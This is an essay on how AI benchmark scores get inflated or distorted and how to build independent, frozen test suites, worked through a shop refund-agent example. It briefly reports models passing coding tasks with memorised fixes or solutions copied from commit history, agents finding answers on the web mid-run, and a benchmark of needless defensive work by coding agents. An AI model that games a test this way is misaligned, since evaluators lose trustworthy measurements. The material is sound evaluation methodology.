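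Three things can contribute to such a drop: tuning to the old images, a difference in kind between the old and new images, and chance in drawing the new sample. Chance could account for only about one point. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer ones came after many more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning had caused the drop, their advantage should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, it grew. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

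The more likely cause was that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed only in how often crowdworkers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. On the set of photographs picked most often, the models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test set. On the set whose selection rates best matched the original's, they scored 11.8 points lower. So an apparently minor choice about which items to include changed average scores by about 14 points without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

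Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner test. It usually splits each test set at random into two parts, so neither is systematically harder. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and the private part decides the winner. In the same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, the busiest of which had 35,000 submissions. Even among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later retrospective, also describes public and private scores that generally move together, though with considerable variance.

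The exceptions are more relevant to a small in-house suite. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One did not have a properly random split, and the other four had very little test data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 100 and 209, and a set of recordings from seven people. To protect against adaptive overfitting, Roelofs and colleagues suggest a reasonable minimum of 10,000 examples, which is 50 times the size of a 200-fixture suite.

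Kaggle's competitors also had less opportunity to overfit than a builder does. They saw only a total score for each submission and never the correct answers, whereas a builder can read every transcript beside its expected outcome. Competitors also knew that hidden data would decide the prize, so overfitting could only hurt them. A builder whose launch depends on the visible score doesn't have that reason to avoid it.

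Software now does some of this tuning too. It can repeatedly rewrite an agent's prompts, tools and scaffold, guided by scores on a few dozen tasks. (The research literature calls the prompts, tools and scaffold together a "harness", which is different from an evaluation harness.) According to *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), some recent papers report final results on the same benchmark tasks that guided the tuning, which makes it hard to tell real improvement from fitting to those tasks.

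*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best result and 34 for the final test. The method had produced clear gains when the search and the test used the same tasks. On the 34 unseen tasks, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points. Each of the 34 tasks is worth almost 3 points, so this test could have missed a modest improvement, but probably not a large one. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the tuning method GEPA, with strong gains on the first set of tasks and weak or negative transfer to the next.

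Automated tuning sometimes transfers to new tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned an agent's prompts on only 24 tasks, then compared the original and tuned prompts on 500 tasks about other topics. The average score, assigned by a model judge, rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the 24 tasks had been larger, and the paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. Picking the highest-scoring version is expected to overstate its score, even when the improvement is real.

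### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Choosing the highest-scoring of several models also inflates scores, even when the builder never sees the test. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased models there and had to publish a rating only for the one they released. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

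To measure the benefit, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the gain from submitting more variants but reported inconsistent figures, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

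Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the effect fades as new votes arrive. It pointed out that the two copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It also said that a policy it published in March 2024 lets every provider test variants if there is capacity, and that it publishes ratings only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address the main point, that a company can test dozens of models and release only the one with the best score.

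The overlapping intervals don't refute that point, because a company that submits many variants benefits from this kind of noise. The intervals in the experiment were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The highest-rated of 27 identical models would then be rated about 20 points too high on average. More votes narrow the intervals, so Arena's figure of 11 points is also plausible.

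Arena is right that fresh votes gradually remove the inflation. For companies that test more than 10 variants at once, it planned to mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. A fixed suite gets no fresh votes, and rerunning the chosen agent on the same 200 fixtures averages out the luck of individual runs but not the luck of which fixtures are in the suite.

Singh and colleagues also found that a company gains from the prompts it collects on the leaderboard. When they raised the share of Arena data in a fixed-size training set from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a static set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result does not show a comparable gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair,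 but most suites are static, and the experiment suggests that training on items similar to theirs can raise a score even if no test item enters the training data.

### When the answers are in the training data

Test items often enter the training data, a problem called *contamination*. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train language models on large amounts of public text and code, which can include published benchmarks and their solutions.

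The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The system receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. Because the projects are public, their developers' fixes are too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of these fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions.

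OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. GPT-5 could see the problem and the official fix, so for the worst cases another judge checked that it had not leaked too much. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identifier and returned details of both the description and the fix.

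These replies are good evidence that the models had seen the material, but a model that can recall a fix when pressed may not use it in an ordinary run. OpenAI's observation that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible is more directly related to scores. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report doesn't explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning refers to the project having added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from the project's release notes rather than the benchmark, but either way it passed using knowledge that was supposed to be unavailable from the task. Such memory is especially useful when a test is flawed, because it can supply a detail that no solver could work out from the description.

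OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems showed strong contamination, or how many points contamination adds to a model's score. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure in training, stopped reporting the scores, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro in eight months. The public score alone can't show whether that rise came from progress, exposure or both.

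Contamination can also happen during a run. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that search the live web and find the answer there, which inflates scores even on a benchmark that was originally clean. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one.

### Measuring the gap between public and hidden tasks

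A natural check is to compare a model's score on the public tasks with its score on similar tasks that nobody has published. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the difference as the inflation gap:

inflation gap = score on the public suite − score on a matched control suite.

Measurements of the gap between scores on a public test and scores on a newly written equivalent vary widely. In 2024, researchers re-created a well-known set of school arithmetic problems and saw accuracy drop by up to 8% on the new version. Another team that year built a counterpart to a public question-answering benchmark and used it only after it passed four statistical tests of similarity. The largest gap they found was 16 points.

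More recent benchmarks have a hidden part from the start. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, published 500 tasks and held back another 500. Most models scored higher on the public tasks, with gaps between −0.8 and +9.6 points. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. On *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, public and private ability estimates for 47 model configurations were almost identical. Their correlation was about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public part.

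*MCP-Atlas* treats its figures only as a signal for further checks, not as a ranking of who trained on the test. With 500 tasks in each half and a pass rate near 50%, the gap between a single model's scores on the two halves has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small gap could be due to chance. All the models also take the same tasks, so if the public half happens to be easier, most of them will show a positive gap, and their agreement adds little evidence of exposure. A difference in difficulty alone doesn't readily explain why the gap would be larger for one company's models than for another's, but the comparison covers only a few models per company.

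Hidden tasks can also differ in kind from public ones. The 858 held-out problems of *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) mirror its 731 public ones but come from different code repositories. This prevents a model from using what it remembers about the public repositories, but a gap between public and held-out scores could also come from harder or less familiar code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that, for coding benchmarks in general, unresolved differences in difficulty could plausibly explain part of a reported gap. The 14-point swing in the ImageNet experiment shows how large such an effect can be.

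Rewording the public items may not avoid this problem, because new wording can make a question harder even though each item serves as its own control. *CleanScore* (2026) cites results on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, where models known to be uncontaminated scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items. Without knowing that the models were uncontaminated, a researcher could have mistaken the whole drop for contamination.

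Models identify the right file to change more accurately on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified than on problems from outside repositories. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that gaps like this don't show how the information reached the model. Training, tuning and a web search during the run can all produce the same gap.

The easiest improvement is to reserve some items when first building the suite. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends choosing a random fraction of the items and releasing them separately or on request. Random selection makes the public and reserved items comparable except for chance differences, which avoids later disputes over whether a control suite matches the public one. The paper notes that none of four widely used older benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU, has such a reserve.

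Even with a random split, a gap of zero is good evidence only that a model isn't relying on memory of particular public items. A builder who trains on thousands of tasks in the same style may still raise the scores on both halves together, as training on Arena-style prompts raised the score on ArenaHard. Only tasks of a different design could show that the improvement is confined to that style.

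## How can fixtures and expected outcomes be derived independently?

Hiding a test suite protects its score from overfitting, but if the builder misread the requirement, the hidden suite will still pass agents that wrongly refuse refunds. To avoid that, people other than the builder have to derive the expected outcomes from the requirement, without seeing her work. One procedure for this has six steps.

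1. Write the requirement down, check each clause for gaps, and take the gaps to whoever owns the rule.
2. Have someone who has not seen the system's code, prompts or outputs write the fixtures, using the requirement, real requests and past failures.
3. Have two people derive each expected outcome separately and note the clause behind it. Then settle their differences.
4. Where several answers are acceptable, write down what all of them must have in common.
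5. Try the suite on correct and faulty solutions made by other people.
6. Freeze the suite before the system's first run, and log every later change with its reason.

### Checking the requirement for gaps

The shop's rule, "refund within 30 days of delivery", leaves unclear whether the day of delivery counts as day one and how the rule applies if half the order arrives a week later. To find such gaps, Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, checks four things about every clause before looking at any results: whether it covers the situation, whether it settles the edge cases, whether it combines with other clauses in only one way, and whether it relies on something that the policy never states.

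Cao asked these questions about the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench and found 17 gaps from the text alone, 15 of them in the airline policy. One gap closely resembles the refund problem. The airline allows cancellation of a booking made "within the last 24 hrs", but the policy doesn't define exactly when the 24 hours start.

Gaps like these can distort scores. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the 50 airline tasks four times. They succeeded in 37% of runs on average on the seven tasks affected by a gap, compared with 51% on the others. All 12 runs failed on one task. The policy for that task lets the agent offer compensation after "changing or cancelling the reservation". The agents treated the change or cancellation as a condition for compensation, but the recorded answer doesn't require it.

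GPT-5's success rate was 32 points lower on the seven tasks, while the other two models' rates were only about 5 points lower. Cao takes this as a sign of ambiguity, because tasks that were merely harder should lower the strongest model's success rate least. With only seven tasks, the pattern could also depend on which tasks were included.

Neither of the two retail gaps affected any task, because the retail tools reject the doubtful actions. A tester with little time could therefore start with the clauses that only the agent enforces. But a tool can only block forbidden actions, so a refund tool that rejects late refunds would not stop the builder's agent from refusing a customer who asks in time.

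The tester also needs to know where the written requirement came from. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, points out that a description generated from faulty code still depends on that code, even if the next tester sees only the description. If the builder summarizes the refund rule from her own instructions, her summary has the same defect, so the tester should ask the shop for its original wording.

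### Choosing the situations

To create an order in the database, the tester has to know how the tables are laid out and what the tools accept. She doesn't need the agent's instructions or past replies, and the experiments on model-written tests showed how readily a test writer follows an implementation after seeing it.

She can use the policy to look for dates on which plausible readings of it give different outcomes. For an order placed on 1 March and delivered on 6 March, four requests are enough to distinguish the two readings and find the end of the period.

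| Request date | Counting from delivery | Counting from the order | What the fixture tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Refund | Refund | Ordinary requests |
| 2 April | Refund | Refuse | The starting date |
| 5 April | Refund | Refuse | The last permitted day |
| 6 April | Refuse | Refuse | The first day that is too late |

Real requests include cases that a reader of the policy would not think of, such as a customer who quotes the wrong order number or asks for a refund and an exchange in one message. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which can be found in bug trackers and support queues. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so a small suite can detect them.

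Complaints are a skewed sample, however, because customers complain when the shop wrongly refuses a refund but seldom when it wrongly grants one. A suite made only from complaints would give a high score to an agent that grants every refund. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested web search in Claude, and wrote some questions that needed a search and others that the model should answer from memory. The refund suite also needs requests that the agent should refuse.

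The record of a past failure also includes the old agent's answer and perhaps the support team's decision. Somebody else should reduce each case to its facts (the order, the dates and the customer's message) before the tester receives it. Otherwise, she may copy the decision instead of applying the policy.

### Two derivations of every outcome

Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. To check this, two people each receive the fixture and the policy, then write down the expected outcome and the policy clause that supports it without conferring. They might do this for 100 refund requests, for example.

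| | Second person permits | Second person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First person permits | 60 | 8 |
| First person refuses | 7 | 25 |

They agree on 85 cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both permit most requests. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. The first person permits 68% of requests and the second permits 67%, so two people deciding at random at those rates would agree on

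0.68 × 0.67 + 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.561,

or about 56% of cases. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

κ = (0.85 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561) ≈ 0.66.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suzuki (2006) warns in *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* that both kappa and the plain agreement rate depend heavily on how common each answer is. If the two people had both permitted 84 requests and both refused one, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still agree on 85%, but kappa would fall to about 0.04. A fixed pass mark for kappa is therefore a poor way to accept or reject a suite.

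Reading the 15 disagreements is more useful. Suppose nine concern requests on the 30th day after delivery, because one person counted the day of delivery as day one. Another four concern orders that arrived in two parcels, and the last two are arithmetic errors. Thirteen of the 15 then come from gaps in the requirement. The builder and any agent that follows the policy face the same gaps, so failing an agent on those cases would penalise it for guessing differently from the tester.

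An adjudicator can correct the slips but should take the two open questions to the shop. If the shop decides that day one is the day after delivery and that each parcel has its own refund period, the policy has to include both answers, and the builder has to receive the new wording but not the fixtures. The two people then derive the outcome again for every fixture that either answer affects, including those where they had agreed.

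The 85 agreements need some checking too, because two people who share an ambiguous summary could misread it the same way every time. If their errors were instead unrelated and equally frequent, 15 disagreements would imply that each was wrong on about eight cases, and that both were wrong on fewer than one. To catch shared misreadings, the adjudicator should compare a random sample of the agreed cases with the shop's original wording. It also helps if one of the two people has handled refunds by hand and learned the rule somewhere other than the summary.

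Some recent benchmarks use parts of this method. *AgentTriage* (2026) evaluates the diagnosis of security incidents involving agents. Two annotators built each of its reference answers without seeing any system's predictions. They disagreed on some part of the answer in 17.5% of the 126 cases, and a third annotator resolved these. Kappa for the policy outcome was 0.786. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of needless defensive work by coding agents, kept its annotators separate from the people who built the tasks. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents notice risks, had three people label each sample. It dropped eight samples, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. If a team can reach the owner of the rule, it is better to ask them to decide ambiguous cases, since dropping those cases also removes the boundary cases where agents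 are most likely to go wrong.

A meeting between annotators can raise agreement without making their judgements more discriminating. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labelled 120 runs of customer-service agents on τ²-bench. They agreed on whether the agent handled the task correctly in 84% of runs, with a kappa of 0.686, but on whether it complied with the policy in only 65%. They then held one planned meeting, settled on a criterion and labelled compliance again separately. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.306 because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

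Im kept the original labels and wrote a reason for each adjudicated one, so other people can check the decisions. The two annotators were Im and a colleague from the same organisation, so they may have shared some assumptions. They also judged finished runs. Deriving outcomes beforehand may be easier because the annotators wouldn't have to interpret a long conversation, but this study can't show that.

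### When several answers are right

An expected outcome doesn't have to be an exact answer. For the request on 2 April, it could be one new refund for the full price of the order and no other change to the database. Anthropic recommends checking outcomes like this rather than a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

The correct value may change during a run. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes insurance tasks in which the reimbursement limit changes after the agent has first seen it. The correct approval is the smaller of the current limit and the claim minus the deductible. The testers can set that formula beforehand, and the grader fills in the limit that applies when the agent approves the claim.

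Evaluators can choose how much of the end state to specify. Im tried a minimal check that compares only whether the agent should have changed the database with whether it did. Of 53 runs in which people judged the agent's decision about whether to change the database wrong, the minimal check marked 24 as failures, while τ²-bench's full comparison marked 40. The minimal check caught all 11 forbidden changes in the sample, but that was guaranteed because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task expected none.

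An agent can violate policy and still reach the correct final state. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy, even though the final state was correct. The refund agent, for example, might pay the right customer without first verifying who was asking. If the policy requires verification, the tester should add a check that it happened before the refund, but she should not add checks for steps that the policy doesn't require.

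Some tasks have too many correct answers to list, but those answers share properties that a grader can check. Liang and colleagues use the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test can check that the copy is in order, that it contains the same items as the original, and that the original is unchanged. If the task doesn't specify an order for tied items, a test that requires one will reject some correct programs. A grader can also check that a refund agent's reply names the right customer order and doesn't announce a refund that is missing from the database.

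A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs must compare. It can expose a mistake even when the tester has not worked out the correct output for either input. Under the shop's rule, changing only the order date must not affect the decision. The tester can run the 2 April fixture twice, first with the order placed on 1 March and then with it placed on 4 March. The builder's agent counts 32 days in the first case and refuses, but counts 29 in the second and pays, so at least one of the decisions must be wrong.

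The tester found the mistake only because she knew the period runs from delivery. If she had shared the builder's misreading, she might have written the opposite relation, that moving the delivery date makes no difference, and the faulty agent would have passed. A metamorphic relation therefore needs a source clause and a second derivation, just like an expected outcome.

Such relations also have conditions. Moving every date forward by ten days should leave the decision unchanged, unless the shop extends its refund period over Christmas. Liang and colleagues caution that a plausible relation can be invalid for inputs that violate an unstated precondition. Because an agent may act differently from one run to the next, comparing how often it grants the refund over repeated runs of each version is safer than comparing two single runs.

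Qualities such as clarity need a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the grader, which the tester should write before reading any of the agent's replies. "Explains the decision well" leaves too much to the grader's judgment, so the rubric should use criteria that two people can check separately, such as "Tells the customer the last date on which a refund was possible." Anthropic suggests grading each dimension on its own and letting a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information.

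### Trying the suite on correct and faulty solutions

A suite can be too strict or too loose even when two people agreed on every outcome. Liang and colleagues recommend measuring both problems with two collections of solutions, some independently confirmed as correct and others independently made to be faulty. For a test suite T,

RejectLegal(T) = correct solutions that fail T / all correct solutions

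DetectFault(T) = faulty solutions that fail T / all faulty solutions.

A good suite has a RejectLegal close to 0 and a DetectFault close to 1. The survey proposes these ratios but reports no measurements of them.

For the refund suite, the solutions can be scripted agents, small programs that follow the same steps and give the same result on every run. Kadu and colleagues use similar scripts to confirm that each task can be completed and that an agent with the targeted weakness will fail it. Suppose other people write 20 correct refund agents and 40 faulty ones, and the tester runs three suites on them.

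| Suite | Correct agents rejected | RejectLegal | Faulty agents caught | DetectFault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests far from the deadline | 0 of 20 | 0% | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Requests near the deadline added | 0 of 20 | 0% | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Also requires the agent to ask for an order number | 5 of 20 | 25% | 36 of 40 | 90% |

The third suite catches the most faulty agents, but it also rejects five correct ones that find the order through the customer's email address, which the policy allows. If a builder later tests 100 versions, 20 of them faulty, the third suite would reject about 18 faulty versions and 20 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong. The second suite would reject about 16 faulty versions and probably few or no correct ones.

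Not all of the third suite's extra detection is useful, either. The four additional agents failed because they didn't ask for an order number, whatever their actual faults were. I would keep the second suite and look for fixtures that expose the eight faulty agents it misses. The second suite's RejectLegal of 0% doesn't prove that it never rejects correct agents, though, because with only 20 correct agents, a true rate as high as 14% would still produce no rejections about one time in 20.

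The builder's original suite would have a RejectLegal of 100%, because every correct agent would issue the refund on 2 April and her wrong expected outcome would fail all of them. That result would reveal the problem immediately, but only if someone else had written the correct agents, because agents she wrote herself would refuse the refund and pass.

The faulty solutions need independent authors too. Kadu and colleagues tested their grading with deliberately corrupted records of runs. It rejected all 26 records designed blind from the published rules, but missed 14 of 39 in an externally generated set. The external set may have been harder, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about a detection rate based on one source of faults.

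### Freezing the suite

Before the system's first run, the tester freezes everything that could affect the score, including the fixtures, expected outcomes, grader, number of runs and rules for deciding which runs count. Kadu and colleagues fixed their task instances, action limits, validity criteria and analysis rules before running any model. Without rules for valid runs, someone can discard an embarrassing failure by deciding afterward that the simulated customer behaved oddly.

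She then computes a *hash* of the files, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. She should send the hash to the shop or publish it with a date, because if she kept it to herself, she could edit the files and compute a new one. The hash doesn't reveal the fixtures, and anyone who later receives the files can use it to check that they haven't changed. The hash can't show that the outcomes are correct, or that nobody ran the agent before the freeze.

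Each frozen outcome keeps its source clause. For 2 April, the entry would give the facts of the order, the outcome "full refund", the wording "within 30 days of delivery", and the two people's original answers. If the shop later extends the period to 60 days, the tester can find every outcome that depends on the old wording. The clause also lets an outsider challenge an outcome without guessing the reason for it. Liang and colleagues consider it an open question whether such links lead to better tests, and warn that a plausible explanation cannot replace a link that someone has checked.

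### Blind reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers use a similar safeguard when they measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a *reference standard*, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the disease. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* require researchers to state whether the people who assessed the reference standard knew the new test's result. If the assessment involves judgement, that knowledge can influence it and make the new test look more accurate than it is. A tester who reads the agent's explanation before the refund policy runs the same risk.

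The orthopaedic guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* includes the same question for studies of AI models. Some studies blind both sides. In the *EDIT-B consortium* study of a blood test for bipolar disorder, the laboratory did not know the clinicians' diagnoses, and the clinicians did not know the laboratory's results.

The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* discusses two analyses that compared studies with and without various design flaws. For some flaws, neither analysis found a statistically significant change in measured accuracy. The article suggests that a flaw can increase one kind of error and decrease another, leaving the combined measure almost unchanged.

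The danger is greater when a study compares two tests. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard strongly biased the difference in accuracy between two tests only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. This could happen when comparing the builder's agent with a competitor's. If the two agents were equally good but scored 95% and 86%, as in the earlier example of shared and unrelated errors, the builder's agent would appear nine points better.

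AI testers have an advantage over medical researchers here. The refund tester can finish writing her expected outcomes before the agent runs, when there is no result to hide from her. In a medical study, a doctor has to examine an actual patient, often at about the same time as the new test, so somebody must keep the results apart.

### Revising an outcome after seeing outputs

The main objection to freezing expected outcomes is that people often discover what they want only when they see what a system produces. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. The developers it studied changed their criteria rapidly, and engaging with model outputs helped them make refinements. The paper compares this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones did not settle. Suppose the refund agent correctly refuses a late request but offers store credit instead,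 which the policy does not mention and the tester never thought of. Freezing the suite does not settle whether the offer is acceptable.

But outputs can also distort the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that participants refined and added criteria after evaluating outputs, and asks how much of this was discovery rather than a response to the particular outputs they saw. To reduce the problem, a tester can write her criteria from one sample of runs, preferably from several systems with their names removed, then freeze the criteria and score only runs she has not read. Criteria that describe quirks of the first sample should be less useful on the new runs.

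Three kinds of revision are legitimate. Cao distinguishes a loophole, where the recorded answer is one of several defensible readings of the policy, from an annotation conflict, where no reading supports it. In a conflict, the tester corrects the recorded answer. For a loophole, the tester asks the owner to clarify the policy or accepts every defensible answer. The tester can also repair the fixture, for instance when the delivery record is missing from the database. Liang and colleagues say that repairing the setup and changing the expected result need different evidence, because replacing the expected result with the system's output can hide the violation that the test should reveal.

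The tester should be able to justify each change to a fixture or expected outcome from the requirement, the owner's decision or a demonstrable defect in the fixture, without mentioning any system's score. "The agent's answer seemed reasonable" isn't enough. If all the agents fail a fixture, the tester has good reason to reread the clause it tests, but the agents may all have misread that clause. Whoever approves the change should not know which system prompted it.

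A legitimate correction to an expected outcome can still be unfair if the tester looks for errors only among the failures. Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of fixtures and the expected outcomes are wrong on 5%. In half of those 5%, the expected outcome matches the agent's mistake, so the agent wrongly passes. In the other half, the agent is right but wrongly fails. These errors cancel out, so the measured pass rate is 90%, which is correct. If the tester reviews only the failures, she corrects only the errors that hurt the agent, and its score rises to 92.5%. If she also reviews the passes, the score returns to 90%. Reviewing one company's failures more closely than another's biases a comparison in the same way.

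Each revision should therefore cover every fixture that depends on the same policy clause. The maintainers of τ³-bench, the next version of the airline benchmark, changed 29 of the 50 tasks one at a time without changing the policy. According to Cao, two tasks that depend on the same ambiguity now have opposite answers. In one, the agent may upgrade a ticket in order to change the flight, and in the other it must refuse. Adding one sentence to the policy would have resolved the ambiguity for both tasks.

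The tester then regrades every stored run of every system, including those that passed, and repeats the runs if the fixture itself has changed. She gives the suite a new version number and hash, logs the old and new outcomes and the reason for the change, and reports scores on both versions. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for evaluations that use a language model as the judge, also asks whether the team changed its criteria after tuning the judge, and what made it stop.

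Some teams remove disputed fixtures instead. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks lists 26 of the original 50. The rest were removed because of wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and other defects. Even though the same tasks are dropped for every system, removal can change how the systems compare. When Cao left out the seven affected τ²-bench tasks, GPT-5's lead over Kimi grew from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

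The tester asks the shop whether agents may offer store credit after the deadline, without saying which agent did. If the shop agrees, she changes the expected outcome for every late request from "no refund" to "no refund, store credit optional". Agents that refuse without offering credit still pass, and any competitor's agent that failed under the first version for offering it now passes too.

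## How often are expected outcomes wrong, and how can a grader be tested?

The fixtures and expected outcomes in a published benchmark usually come from people who have never seen the system being tested. These people can't copy the system's mistakes, but they do make their own. In the four benchmarks with the most informative audits, reviewers found faults in 16% to 42% of the tasks.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

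SWE-bench Pro comes from outside the companies whose models usually top its rankings. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI released the benchmark, whose 731 public tasks cover four programming languages. In each task, the model has to make a code change drawn from a software project's history, and the grader runs tests that the project's own developers wrote for that change.

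OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led to the withdrawal. An automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents explored each project's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. They repeated this several times before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They had to form an opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they could use the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks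 are broken overall.

Most of the faults were of four types:

- Overly strict tests require details that the task doesn't specify, so they reject correct solutions.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

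The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail.

The developers who wrote such tests did nothing wrong, because they wrote them to confirm that their own changes worked. These tests can depend on names and formats the developers chose along the way, which becomes a flaw when a benchmark uses the tests to judge other people's solutions to the same problem.

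Of the four types, strict tests lower scores, while low-coverage tests raise them. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents named it in only 4.1%. Some broken tasks must be passable, since the best reported score is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. By the agents' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56.

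Low coverage can explain some of those passes. Other models may have guessed the missing detail or found it somewhere. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history.

The true share of broken tasks could be higher than either count, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If a tenth of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was probably least likely to flag tests that accept wrong solutions.

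OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because its own models are scored on this benchmark. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a different benchmark, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook a competing agent from Anthropic. OpenAI's interest is a reason to want an outside audit, although Artificial Analysis had its own reasons for dropping the benchmark. The 731 tasks are public, so anyone can check whether a particular test contradicts its task description.

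### From 59.4% of hard problems to 16% of the benchmark

OpenAI has been just as critical of a benchmark it curated itself. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In February 2026, along with the evidence of contamination, it reported that many of the remaining tests still reject correct solutions.

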